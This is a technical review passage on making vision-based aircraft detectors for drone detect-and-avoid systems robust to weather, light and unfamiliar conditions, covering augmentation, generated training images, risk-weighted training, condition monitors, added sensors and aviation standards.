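Fine-tuning on artificially degraded images improved all eight detectors that Arsenos and colleagues tested in real flights, but on average it recovered only about a sixth of the accuracy they had lost. In other tests, accuracy improved more when training included photographs taken in conditions where the detector did poorly, or generated pictures of rare aircraft. These gains came mostly where the added images resembled the test images. There is little evidence that any of these methods helps in conditions missing from the training images.

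### Training on corrupted images

The cheapest remedy reuses the existing photographs. A program adds fog, noise or blur to a training image and keeps the original box, because the aircraft has not moved. If $k$ is a corruption drawn at random, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{k}\,[\ell(f(k(x)),\,y)]$$

A fine edge that disappears under blur no longer lowers the loss reliably, so training favours features that survive the corruption.

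Arsenos and colleagues fine-tuned their eight detectors on AOT training images with the seven AOT-C corruptions applied. They then tested the detectors on 10,641 images from two drones, one with a DJI Mavic's built-in camera and the other with a GoPro. The images cover about 35 minutes of video at five images a second. They include cloud, light rain and changes in lighting, as well as intruder aircraft that suddenly change speed, direction or height.

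The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5. The last column is the gain in AP on the real flights divided by the original AP gap between the AOT test set and the real flights.

| Detector | AOT, before | AOT, after | Real flights, before | Real flights, after | Gain in real flights | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 37.3 | 48.6 | 11.3 | 41% |
| YOLOv8 | 56.4 | 56.1 | 24.8 | 30.4 | 5.6 | 18% |
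| YOLOX | 69.3 | 66.4 | 32.7 | 37.9 | 5.2 | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 35.7 | 36.1 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 2.5 | 12% |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 | 51.2 | 29.0 | 32.9 | 3.9 | 16% |
| DiffusionDet | 63.8 | 62.4 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 | 2% |
| DETR | 58.7 | 58.1 | 33.4 | 39.1 | 5.7 | 23% |
| CenterNet2 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 38.9 | 42.3 | 3.4 | 12% |
| Mean | 58.5 | 57.5 | 29.9 | 34.7 | 4.8 | 17% |

YOLOv5 lost 27.3 points in the real flights and regained 11.3, which left it 16 points below its original AOT score. No other detector recovered more than a quarter of its loss. Scores on the AOT test set fell by only about one point on average, and YOLOX had the largest drop, 2.9 points.

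Changes to training may not be able to recover all of the lost performance, because the real flights could be harder for any detector. Training a network on some of the flights and testing it on the others would better estimate the achievable score.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The real flights differed from AOT in camera, place, weather, light and the intruder's movements, and Arsenos and colleagues report a single score covering all these differences. Artificial fog and rain had hardly lowered AP in AOT-C, so the training had little weather-related loss to correct. Better tolerance of blur and camera noise may explain more of the improvement. Fine-tuning also gave the networks extra training, and the study did not compare them with networks fine-tuned for equally long on clean images.

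Detectors regain lost accuracy much more easily when the same program corrupts both the training and test images. In *Image Synthesisation and Data Augmentation for Safe Object Detection*, Vidimlic, Levin and colleagues (2021) trained a Faster R-CNN detector on airport images from in-flight video and stock photographs. They then added artificial snow, rain, fog, cloud, brightness changes and motion blur to the test images, and included a few scenes with pasted objects. Average precision for aircraft, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell from 58.8 to 42.7. After further training on images altered in the same ways, it rose to 55.7.

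The recovery was 81 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for Faster R-CNN in the real flights. The two experiments differ in many respects, but a network can learn the particular look of one program's fog, so a high score on corruptions that match those used in training is weak evidence of how well it will perform in real weather.

### Choosing which photographs to add

Another remedy is to give difficult conditions more weight in training. If an engineer gives condition $c$ the weight $w_c$, training minimises

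$$\sum_c w_c\,R_c(f)$$

instead of weighting each condition by how often it happens to occur. Suppose that 5 per cent of the images show poor visibility. Using each of them ten times as often raises their share to 34 per cent, although the network may start to memorise them. If no images show snow, no weighting can help, and the team has to find or take some.

*The Aircraft Context Dataset* was an early attempt to find out which photographs were needed. Steininger, Widhalm and colleagues (2021) collected 4,260 video clips from YouTube and labelled 42,067 frames of crewed aircraft and drones. They tagged the images for weather, lighting, background and image quality so they could score a detector separately on the images with each tag.

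For crewed aircraft, the detector did worst on images badly degraded by compression, blur or noise, where its mAP was 13.6 points below its overall level. It was 4.8 points below in fog and 4.3 points below for aircraft on the ground, but 6.3 points above for aircraft against clear sky. This agrees with AOT-C, where noise and blur hurt detection more than fog did, and here the degradation was in real footage.

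Drones gave the opposite result in fog, with an mAP 7.9 points above the overall level. Fog is unlikely to make drones easier to find, so those images were probably easier for another reason, perhaps because the drones were closer. Rain and snow were too rare to analyse. Steininger and colleagues suggest using the foggy images more often or collecting more of them, but they tested neither.

Panev and colleagues tested vehicle detection in overhead images, so their evidence is indirect for aircraft. They used generated pictures to find the types of scene where detection was weak, then added real photographs of those scenes to the training data: 2,284 of central Miami, 2,000 of industrial Los Angeles and 2,000 of desert around Phoenix. The original training sets had 28,458 to 146,993 images. AP on the generated pictures rose in all nine tests, by 0.9 to 13.4 points.

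After training on the Utah collection and the added photographs, all nine detectors scored between 92 and 96, so those that had scored lowest gained the most. ViTDet rose from 81.6 to 95.0, while Faster R-CNN, which already scored 93.8 after training on DOTAv2, rose only to 94.7.

For the detectors trained on DOTAv2, the researchers also tried adding the same number of randomly chosen images. This lowered the scores of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 in most types of scene, whereas the targeted photographs raised YOLOv8's urban score by 11.7 points. But the random images came from COCO and a collection of overhead images from New Zealand. Drawing random overhead scenes from the same American sources as the targeted ones would show whether the benefit came from choosing scenes where the detectors did poorly or from adding sharp American imagery.

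The main work is labelling the added photographs. The researchers did this in the same way as for the generated pictures, with a person checking 24,885 proposed boxes. In earlier studies that Panev and colleagues cite, checking a box took about a second and drawing one took 26 seconds. At those speeds, checking the proposals would take about seven hours, and drawing the 14,824 accepted boxes by hand would take more than 100. Checking proposals is faster, but it leaves some labels missing.

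### Generating pictures of rare aircraft

If photographs are scarce, a generative model can produce more. Delgado-Rosa and colleagues used FLUX, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to add helicopters to their satellite images. They adapted it with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves each large matrix of weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + BA$$

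Here $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 160,000 adjustable weights instead of 100 million, so the adaptation can run on a single workstation.

The model produced about 2,226 pictures of helicopters at airports and industrial sites, in the countryside, on coasts and in deserts. A detector trained earlier in the project then drew boxes around the helicopters. This saves labour but can pass on the detector's mistakes, because training treats any helicopter without a box as background.

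Ordinary augmentation of the real images raised overall mAP from 77.9 to 81.6, and the generated helicopters raised it only to 82.2. The generated images improved helicopter detection much more, raising its F1 score by about 0.13. Both training sets had roughly 18,000 examples of each class, so the improvement probably came from greater variety rather than from more helicopters.

These scores are open to doubt because the published counts include more than 17,000 aircraft, while the validation and test images should contain only about 8,200 if aircraft are spread evenly through the dataset. The evaluation may therefore have included altered copies or training images, although Delgado-Rosa and colleagues say they left the validation and test images unaltered.

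The new backgrounds also do not make the system work in new weather or darkness. It uses an optical camera, so Delgado-Rosa and colleagues limit it to cloudless daylight scenes and propose radar or infrared sensors for other conditions. They suggest that the detector still misses some aircraft because the generated pictures lack the varied lighting and sensor noise of difficult real images. They recommend rechecking the detector whenever the satellite's target area changes, since the generated backgrounds could cause it to make errors.

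Generated images can also adapt a detector to a particular new place. Fang and colleagues did this for vehicles photographed from above, so this evidence is indirect too. They had fully labelled images from New Zealand, but their Utah images were marked only for whether they contained a vehicle. They trained Stable Diffusion, another image generator, on both sets and used it to produce labelled images that resembled the Utah ones.

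| Detector | AP in Utah, trained on New Zealand images | AP in Utah, trained with generated Utah images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 69.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 68.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 75.4 |
| ViTDet | 55.7 | 72.0 |

The method located vehicles in the generated pictures using the generator's attention maps, which show the parts of a picture most closely linked to the word "car". The coarsest maps have only 8 by 8 cells, so Fang and colleagues used patches 112 pixels wide. Each cell then covers an area 14 pixels across, and a car is about 40 pixels long. A distant aircraft 14 pixels wide would span only one cell, so the method would probably need finer maps to label air-to-air images.

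### Starting from a large pretrained model

A detector can also start from a network already trained on a very large and varied collection of images. The engineer can freeze this backbone, so that its weights no longer change, and train only a smaller detector on its features. Training on a narrow set of aircraft images then cannot overwrite features the backbone learned from other weather or places.

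*DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art accuracy on COCO for a detector built this way. The detector's lead was especially clear on COCO-O, which has the same kinds of everyday object in images unlike ordinary photographs. This is indirect evidence that a pretrained backbone can make a detector more robust. The detector's memory use is a drawback on small aircraft and satellites. Its trainable part alone has about 100 million weights, which take up 100 MB at one byte each, but the accelerator chosen for the nanosatellite has 8 MB of fast memory.

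Open-vocabulary detectors need no training on the target objects. They convert a written name and each region of an image into lists of numbers, then report the regions whose numbers closely match the name's. In principle, an operator could type "aircraft" and use the detector immediately.

Open-vocabulary detectors have done badly on overhead images. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them on 3,592 images containing 80 types of object. The best, OWLv2, found 24.7 per cent of the objects and produced 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. The test was lenient, because it counted a box as correct if it covered at least 70 per cent of the object, even if the box was much too large.

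Tsourveloudis attributes the failures mainly to confusion between similar categories. Grounding DINO, another of the five, found 0.3 per cent of the objects when it searched for all 80 types at once, and 3.9 per cent when it searched only for the types present in each image, one at a time. Confusing names clearly mattered, but the detector still missed 96 per cent of the objects in the narrower search, so unfamiliar overhead views were probably the larger problem.

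Further training on overhead images helps considerably. In *OS-W2S* (2025), Grounding DINO's AP rose from 7.7 without such training to 17.8 after adaptation to overhead images and 57.3 after fine-tuning. In the Utah test, three open-vocabulary detectors scored between 8.7 and 17.9, while ordinary detectors scored at least 50, even though their training images came from other places.

These results are for vehicles or for many object types combined. Aircraft might be easier to detect because their outline from above is distinctive and their name is a common word. There seem to be no published tests of open-vocabulary detectors on aircraft in flight, and little evidence on how well large frozen backbones detect them.

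### Do the gains carry over to other conditions?

For aircraft, training on corrupted images has the most direct evidence of helping in new conditions, because the real flights used cameras and lighting that were not in the training set. In one example from Arsenos and colleagues, fine-tuning removed a false alarm under intense light, which is not one of their seven corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues, cited by Vidimlic and colleagues, found that detectors for everyday and street photographs handled artificial noise, blur and weather better after training on pictures repainted in other artistic styles. Training images may therefore be useful without closely imitating the weather.

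Adding photographs of one type of scene may improve detection in other types too. When Panev and colleagues added only urban photographs to ViTDet's DOTAv2 training set, its AP over nine types of scene rose from 86.3 to 95.9. If every type counted equally, raising the urban score from 0 to 100 would add only about 11 points to the overall AP. Other scenes therefore probably improved as well, unless the urban pictures contained most of the vehicles. The researchers did not test whether photographs taken in one kind of weather help in another.

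The experiments with generative models provide little evidence about how to reduce failures in conditions that weren't anticipated during training. Fang and colleagues needed pictures of Utah to improve detection in Utah, so their method adapts a detector to a place the team already knows. Delgado-Rosa and colleagues chose the four helicopter backgrounds in advance and did not report accuracy on a fifth.

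It is hard to say which conditions are new to a pretrained model. A detector's own training images may contain no fog, but a backbone trained on a vast collection of pictures has probably processed many foggy ones. Good results in fog would still be useful to an operator, but they would not show that the detector could cope with a condition absent from both collections, such as the view from an unusual camera.

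Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch studied weather more directly, using small drones filmed from the ground. For *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), they took 15 simulated flights from an existing dataset that had only clear or overcast skies and re-rendered them in different seasons, with rain, snow and fog. They kept the drone and camera in the same positions, so each new picture has a counterpart in clear weather. They argue that rendering is better than painting rain onto a photograph, because painted streaks ignore the distances and light in the scene.

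Adding the 55,187 new images to training reduced both misses and false alarms on real photographs, and worked best when combined with general simulated images. But the real photographs showed summer and winter scenes with little or no visible rain, snow or fog. The gain is evidence that simulated weather and seasons can improve detection in ordinary conditions, but it does not establish that they help in a real snowstorm. Testing that is hard because public collections of real drone photographs almost never show falling rain or snow, as Lenhard and colleagues found.

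## What do detection failures mean in flight, and how can a system guard against them?

A detect-and-avoid system can cope with a detector that misses an intruder in one frame out of ten if the misses are scattered, but it cannot react to an intruder that the detector misses for the whole encounter. In the AVOIDDS simulations, the narrow network led to 15 per cent more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the broad one. Operators can reduce the danger by limiting when and where the system flies, measuring conditions during the flight and adding sensors that do not depend on daylight.

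### Scattered misses and blind flights

In an example with invented numbers, detector A has a 0.1 probability of missing an intruder in each frame, regardless of what happened in earlier frames. At ten frames a second, the probability of missing the intruder for a full second is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion.

Detector B is blind in the conditions of 2 per cent of flights, and on the other flights it misses 8.2 per cent of frames at random. Its overall miss rate is the same as A's:

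$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.082 \approx 0.10$$

But B misses ten frames in a row about 2 per cent of the time, 200 million times as often as A. Both have 90 per cent recall per frame, so an engineer who compared only recall would rate them equal. A tracking program widens the difference, because it can bridge a gap of a few frames but needs some detections to start from.

Real detectors probably fall between A and B, because neighbouring frames share the same light, background and view of the intruder.

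Safety studies usually report a risk ratio, which *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) defines as the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it, over a weighted set of encounters. Like recall, this ratio depends on how common the hard conditions are.

If detector B prevents every NMAC except on blind flights, its risk ratio is 0.02. The same detector has a risk ratio of 0.30 for an operator who flies mostly at dusk and has 30 per cent of encounters in the blind conditions.

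### From detection scores to collisions

Smyers and colleagues tested both AVOIDDS networks in 8,640 simulated encounters, 30 for each of the 288 combinations of conditions. In each encounter, two aircraft fly nearly head-on in straight lines at 60 to 70 metres a second, and unless one manoeuvres, they pass within 100 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically. That is close enough to count as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which the study defines as coming within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

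At each step, X-Plane renders the view from the ownship and the network processes the image. If the network detects the intruder, the simulator gives the intruder's position to a controller, which looks up the best advisory, such as a climb or descent at a certain rate, in a table. Because the position comes from the simulator, this setup leaves out the errors a real camera system makes when estimating distance.

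The NMAC rate was 14.3 per cent with the broad network and 16.5 per cent with the narrow one, or about 1,240 and 1,430 encounters. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.143 \times 0.857}{8640} + \frac{0.165 \times 0.835}{8640}} \approx 0.0055$$

The difference of 0.022 is four times as large, so the random choice of encounters is very unlikely to explain it, but chance differences between training runs could.

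The narrow network had higher recall on the test images but also more near mid-air collisions (NMACs), so an engineer who chose by recall would have picked the less safe network. Choosing by mAP would have led to the network with fewer NMACs.

| Encounters | Broad network, NMACs | Narrow network, NMACs | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.3% | 16.5% | 2.2 |
| Clear sky | 15.8% | 18.8% | 3.0 |
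| Stratus | 14.2% | 17.4% | 3.2 |
| Palo Alto | 14.4% | 16.0% | 1.6 |
| Boston | 14.7% | 16.3% | 1.6 |
| Oshkosh | 14.0% | 15.7% | 1.7 |
| Reno | 14.1% | 18.0% | 3.9 |
| Morning | 14.0% | 17.8% | 3.8 |
| Midday | 14.0% | 14.8% | 0.8 |
| Afternoon | 14.4% | 15.3% | 0.9 |
| Late afternoon | 14.9% | 18.1% | 3.2 |

Both networks again had their highest NMAC rate under clear sky, which was unexpected. Location had a less consistent effect. The narrow network lost the most mAP at Boston, but its NMAC rate rose no more there than at Palo Alto, where it had trained. Each increase for a region or time of day has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the increases at Reno, in the morning and in the late afternoon are clear, but the smaller ones could be chance. The sun is low in the early morning and late afternoon in January, which may be why the narrow network did worst at those hours, although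 its training images included mornings at Palo Alto.

### Why was the easiest aircraft to detect not the safest?

| Intruder | Broad network, mAP | Broad network, NMACs | Time steps with an alert | Narrow network, NMACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-800 | 0.983 | 14.1% | 28.0% | 15.2% |
| King Air C90 | 0.852 | 13.2% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 0.750 | 15.7% | 12.4% | 17.9% |

The broad network detected the Boeing best, but encounters with the King Air ended in slightly fewer NMACs. This may be chance, since the gap of 0.9 points is about one standard error and the Boeing had the lowest NMAC rate with the narrow network. More surprisingly, one in seven encounters with the Boeing ended in an NMAC with the broad network, even though that network detected it in 98.8 per cent of the test images.

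Smyers and colleagues do not give a cause, but the timing of detections probably matters. In the dataset, the average distance to the intruder is about 400 metres for the two smaller aircraft and 600 metres for the Boeing. If two aircraft fly head-on towards each other, each at 65 metres a second, they close a 400-metre gap in three seconds. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute needs four seconds to gain 100 feet, not counting the time it takes to start the climb. A detection at 100 metres therefore raises the mAP but comes too late to help.

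Late detection is a less likely explanation for the Boeing, because the system issued alerts in 28 per cent of the time steps. Some of those alerts may have come earlier than the controller needed. Other NMACs may have happened because the intruder was outside the camera's view or the controller's manoeuvre was inadequate. Researchers could check by running the same encounters with the intruder's position always available. If 12 per cent still ended in an NMAC, the broad network's detection errors would account for only about 2 percentage points of its 14.3 per cent NMAC rate.

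### Weighting errors by the harm they cause

Ordinary training treats a miss at 100 metres and a miss at 800 metres alike. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, instead weight each situation by how much a miss there raises the risk of a collision. They describe a situation $s$ by whether an intruder is present, its relative height and vertical speed, the controller's previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For each situation they calculate two expected costs, $Q(s,1)$ if the detector misses the intruder now and $Q(s,0)$ if it detects it. The calculation assumes that later misses occur at the rate measured for an ordinary detector. The weight is the difference:

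$$w(s) = Q(s,1) - Q(s,0)$$

The next table uses invented probabilities of an NMAC as the costs.

| Time left | If the detector misses now | If it detects now | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 8 seconds | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 35 seconds | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The weight is largest when there is just enough time to avoid the collision, because a detection two seconds before impact comes too late to matter, and a detector with 35 seconds left will have many more chances.

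Corso and colleagues use the weights in two ways. When they generate training images, they draw random situations and keep the heavily weighted ones more often. They also add a term to the loss, where $\hat p$ is the detector's confidence that an aircraft is present and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{detector}} + \lambda\,\big[\hat p\,Q(s,0) + (1-\hat p)\,Q(s,1)\big]$$

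Raising $\hat p$ by a small amount lowers the added term by $\lambda\,w(s)$ times that amount. Training therefore raises the confidence most strongly where a detection would help most.

They trained three YOLOv5 networks with each method and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in an NMAC. Choosing the training images by weight reduced NMACs by 33 per cent compared with training on images in which the intruder's position was uniformly random. Changing the loss alone reduced them slightly, and the two methods together reduced them by 37 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the images by weight, which any team with a simulator could do.

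The added term does not penalize false alarms, because Corso and colleagues assume that they make the system less efficient but do not raise the risk of a collision. That assumption may not hold in busy airspace, where an unnecessary climb could bring the ownship closer to a third aircraft.

The method also suits scattered misses better than flights on which the detector keeps missing aircraft. Its description of a situation does not include weather or light, so in its calculations a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. This is why a miss at 35 seconds is nearly harmless in the invented table. If darkness caused the miss, the detector would probably fail in the later frames too, and the correct value would be close to 1. Adding light and visibility to the description would let the weights reflect this.

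### Failures that nobody notices

*AegisBench* tested person detectors on drone photographs, which gives indirect evidence of how completely an aircraft detector can fail in poor light. Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR found 75 to 89 per cent of the people in normal light. When a program reduced the light to about 4.5 per cent of its original level, similar to a dim dusk, and added matching noise, all three found nobody in either of two datasets. Their mAP was at most 0.01, so lowering the confidence threshold would not have helped.

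On 300 real photographs taken at dusk or night, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people. Darkness may not be the only reason, because the photographs showed city scenes unlike the training images and there was no daytime comparison. Extra training on milder artificial darkness raised recall at the darkest level from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19, but YOLOv11 then found 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs.

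An operator who sees no boxes on a night video cannot tell whether the scene is empty or the detector is missing aircraft. Other failures are easier to notice. On one dataset, artificial sun glare on water raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655, an increase that would quickly make an operator suspicious.

A detector that has stopped detecting aircraft could go unnoticed even longer in collision avoidance, because there is usually no other aircraft nearby. The current edition of F3442, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), assumes that a drone meets a small crewed aircraft no more than once in four days on average. A detector that fails at dusk could report no aircraft on every evening flight for a week, which is what a working detector would usually report too.

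### Limiting when and where the system flies

The simplest safeguard is to use the system only in conditions where it has proved reliable. Its developers state an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work and have shown that it does. For a small drone, these might be daylight, at least 8 km of visibility and no snow on the ground. F3442 allows operators to restrict flights by place, time of day and weather.

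The domain should also exclude dangerous combinations of conditions, such as haze at dusk, which separate limits for each condition would miss. Searches like AutoODD are meant to find these combinations.

ViSafe rarely avoided intruders below the horizon, and operators can't control where an intruder will appear. Flying low helps, because most crewed aircraft will then be higher than the drone and appear against the sky, but helicopters and crop dusters also fly low.

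### Can the system tell when conditions are bad?

Weather and light can change after take-off, so the drone also needs a way to tell when it has left its domain. Light is easier to monitor than weather, and *AegisBench* recommends measuring it on board, which takes only a cheap sensor. If the light falls below the tested level, the drone can switch to another sensor, return or land.

Visibility is much harder to measure from an aircraft. Mourning, Wang and Murray (2025), in *AIR-VIEW*, tried to estimate it from photographs. They paired each of 147,182 images from 444 sites in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) weather-camera network with a visibility reading from the same site. The best of four methods came within 1.5 miles (2.4 km) of the reading for 77 per cent of the images.

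An error of that size could make a monitor substantially overestimate an aircraft's contrast. If visibility is 4 km, an aircraft 2 km away keeps 22 per cent of its contrast, but a monitor that read 6.4 km would give an estimate of 39 per cent. The dataset is weakest in the conditions that matter most, with only 28 images where visibility is below one mile. The method also performs poorly at night.

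Networks that estimate visibility also have trouble generalising. Those trained on three other image collections were mostly wrong by 4 to 5 miles on AIR-VIEW, compared with about 1.8 miles for networks trained on AIR-VIEW itself. AIR-VIEW's cameras are also fixed to the ground, so a network trained on its images would face another change of viewpoint on a moving aircraft.

A more general monitor looks for unfamiliar images. One common method takes the list of numbers $z$ that a network calculates from an image and measures how far it is from the average $\mu$ of the training images:

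$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how much the numbers normally vary and vary together. The system raises an alarm if $D$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a monitor raises an alarm on 90 per cent of detector B's blind flights and on 5 per cent of the others. It would cut unprotected flights from 2 to 0.2 per cent, but it would interrupt 6.7 per cent of all flights, and about three quarters of those interruptions would be unnecessary.

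A detector can also work on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. The narrow AVOIDDS network found most aircraft in places it had not trained on, while stratus was hard for the broad network even though its training set included stratus. An intruder 14 pixels wide barely changes the numbers for a whole image, so the monitor might flag an unfamiliar landscape but miss an unfamiliar aircraft.

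### Adding radar and other sensors

A second camera with the same detector helps little on a blind flight, because both cameras fail together. A different kind of sensor can help much more. If a radar misses 5 per cent of intruders regardless of the light, the chance that both it and detector B fail for a whole encounter is about 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent. This assumes that the radar's misses are independent of the camera's. However, intruders close to the ground can be hard for both sensors to detect, since the radar also receives echoes from the ground.

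The cheapest additional source is ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. But gliders and ultralights may not carry a transponder, so other aircraft need radar or a visible-light or infrared camera to detect them (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). *AegisBench* recommends thermal infrared for night searches because it does not depend on daylight.

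Combining the sensors requires care because the lack of a camera detection is weak evidence that the sky is empty. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, builds a separate track from each source. It then matches the tracks that belong to the same aircraft and uses the best source for each aircraft. It can therefore keep using a radar track after the camera has lost the intruder.

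Some drone systems detect other aircraft without a camera. Military Aerospace's *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes a commercial product with two versions. The light version receives ADS-B broadcasts, and the larger one adds radar to detect aircraft without transponders. The article reports that the manufacturer's flight tests were successful but gives no risk ratio.

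The system could also use ADS-B to check the camera during flight. When a nearby aircraft broadcasts its position, the system can calculate where that aircraft should appear in the image and record whether the detector finds it. Repeated misses within the detector's normal range would show that it is failing before it has to detect an aircraft that is not broadcasting. This would test the detector in the light and weather of that flight, and would work best where broadcasting aircraft are common.

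### What standards and regulators require

F3442 covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots in low- and medium-risk airspace. It does not require a particular type of sensor, so a camera system has to meet the same safety targets as a radar. The standard applies day and night, in good and poor visibility, although it allows for limitations in some systems.

*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) reports that the 2020 edition set a maximum risk ratio of 0.30 for encounters with crewed aircraft without ADS-B. It concludes that this would be at least as safe as pilots watching out for each other. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* gives a target of 0.18 for intruders that broadcast ADS-B.

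Because every AVOIDDS encounter would have ended in an NMAC without avoidance, the rates of 14.3 and 16.5 per cent are also risk ratios of 0.143 and 0.165. Both are below 0.30, but that doesn't show that either network would comply, because the images were simulated, the controller received exact positions and nearly all the encounters were close to head-on. ViSafe's simulated results would average 0.30 or less only if at most about a quarter of the intruders were below the horizon.

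A companion document, ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), describes how to obtain the ratio. Developers first use flight tests to check their simulation models, then estimate the risk ratio from many simulated encounters and further flights. For a camera, this works only in conditions where someone has checked the model against real images. If all the test flights are on clear days, the simulated result for fog comes from an untested model. An authority would also learn more from a separate ratio for each condition than from a single overall ratio.

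ASTM may change the targets. A work item it began in July 2025, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), includes reviewing the risk ratios and what crews need to know when detect-and-avoid performance is degraded.

The published scope of F3442 does not mention machine learning. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define an operational design domain, show that their data represent it and monitor whether the system is still inside it.

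In the United States, the FAA is preparing Part 108, rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) advises manufacturers to align their designs with industry standards that the FAA accepts. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule was still under federal review, with a deadline of 7 December.

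FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that the proposed version would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds busy airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would generally have to give way to drones, unless they were taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

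More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right-of-way proposal. Some objected that crewed aircraft could not practically give way to drones, and others that detect-and-avoid equipment was too expensive and of unproven value. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance* gives the first objection some support, noting that a pilot may be unable to see a small drone in time to avoid it. A drone and a glider that is not broadcasting might therefore fail to detect each other, even if the drone's operator has complied with the rule.
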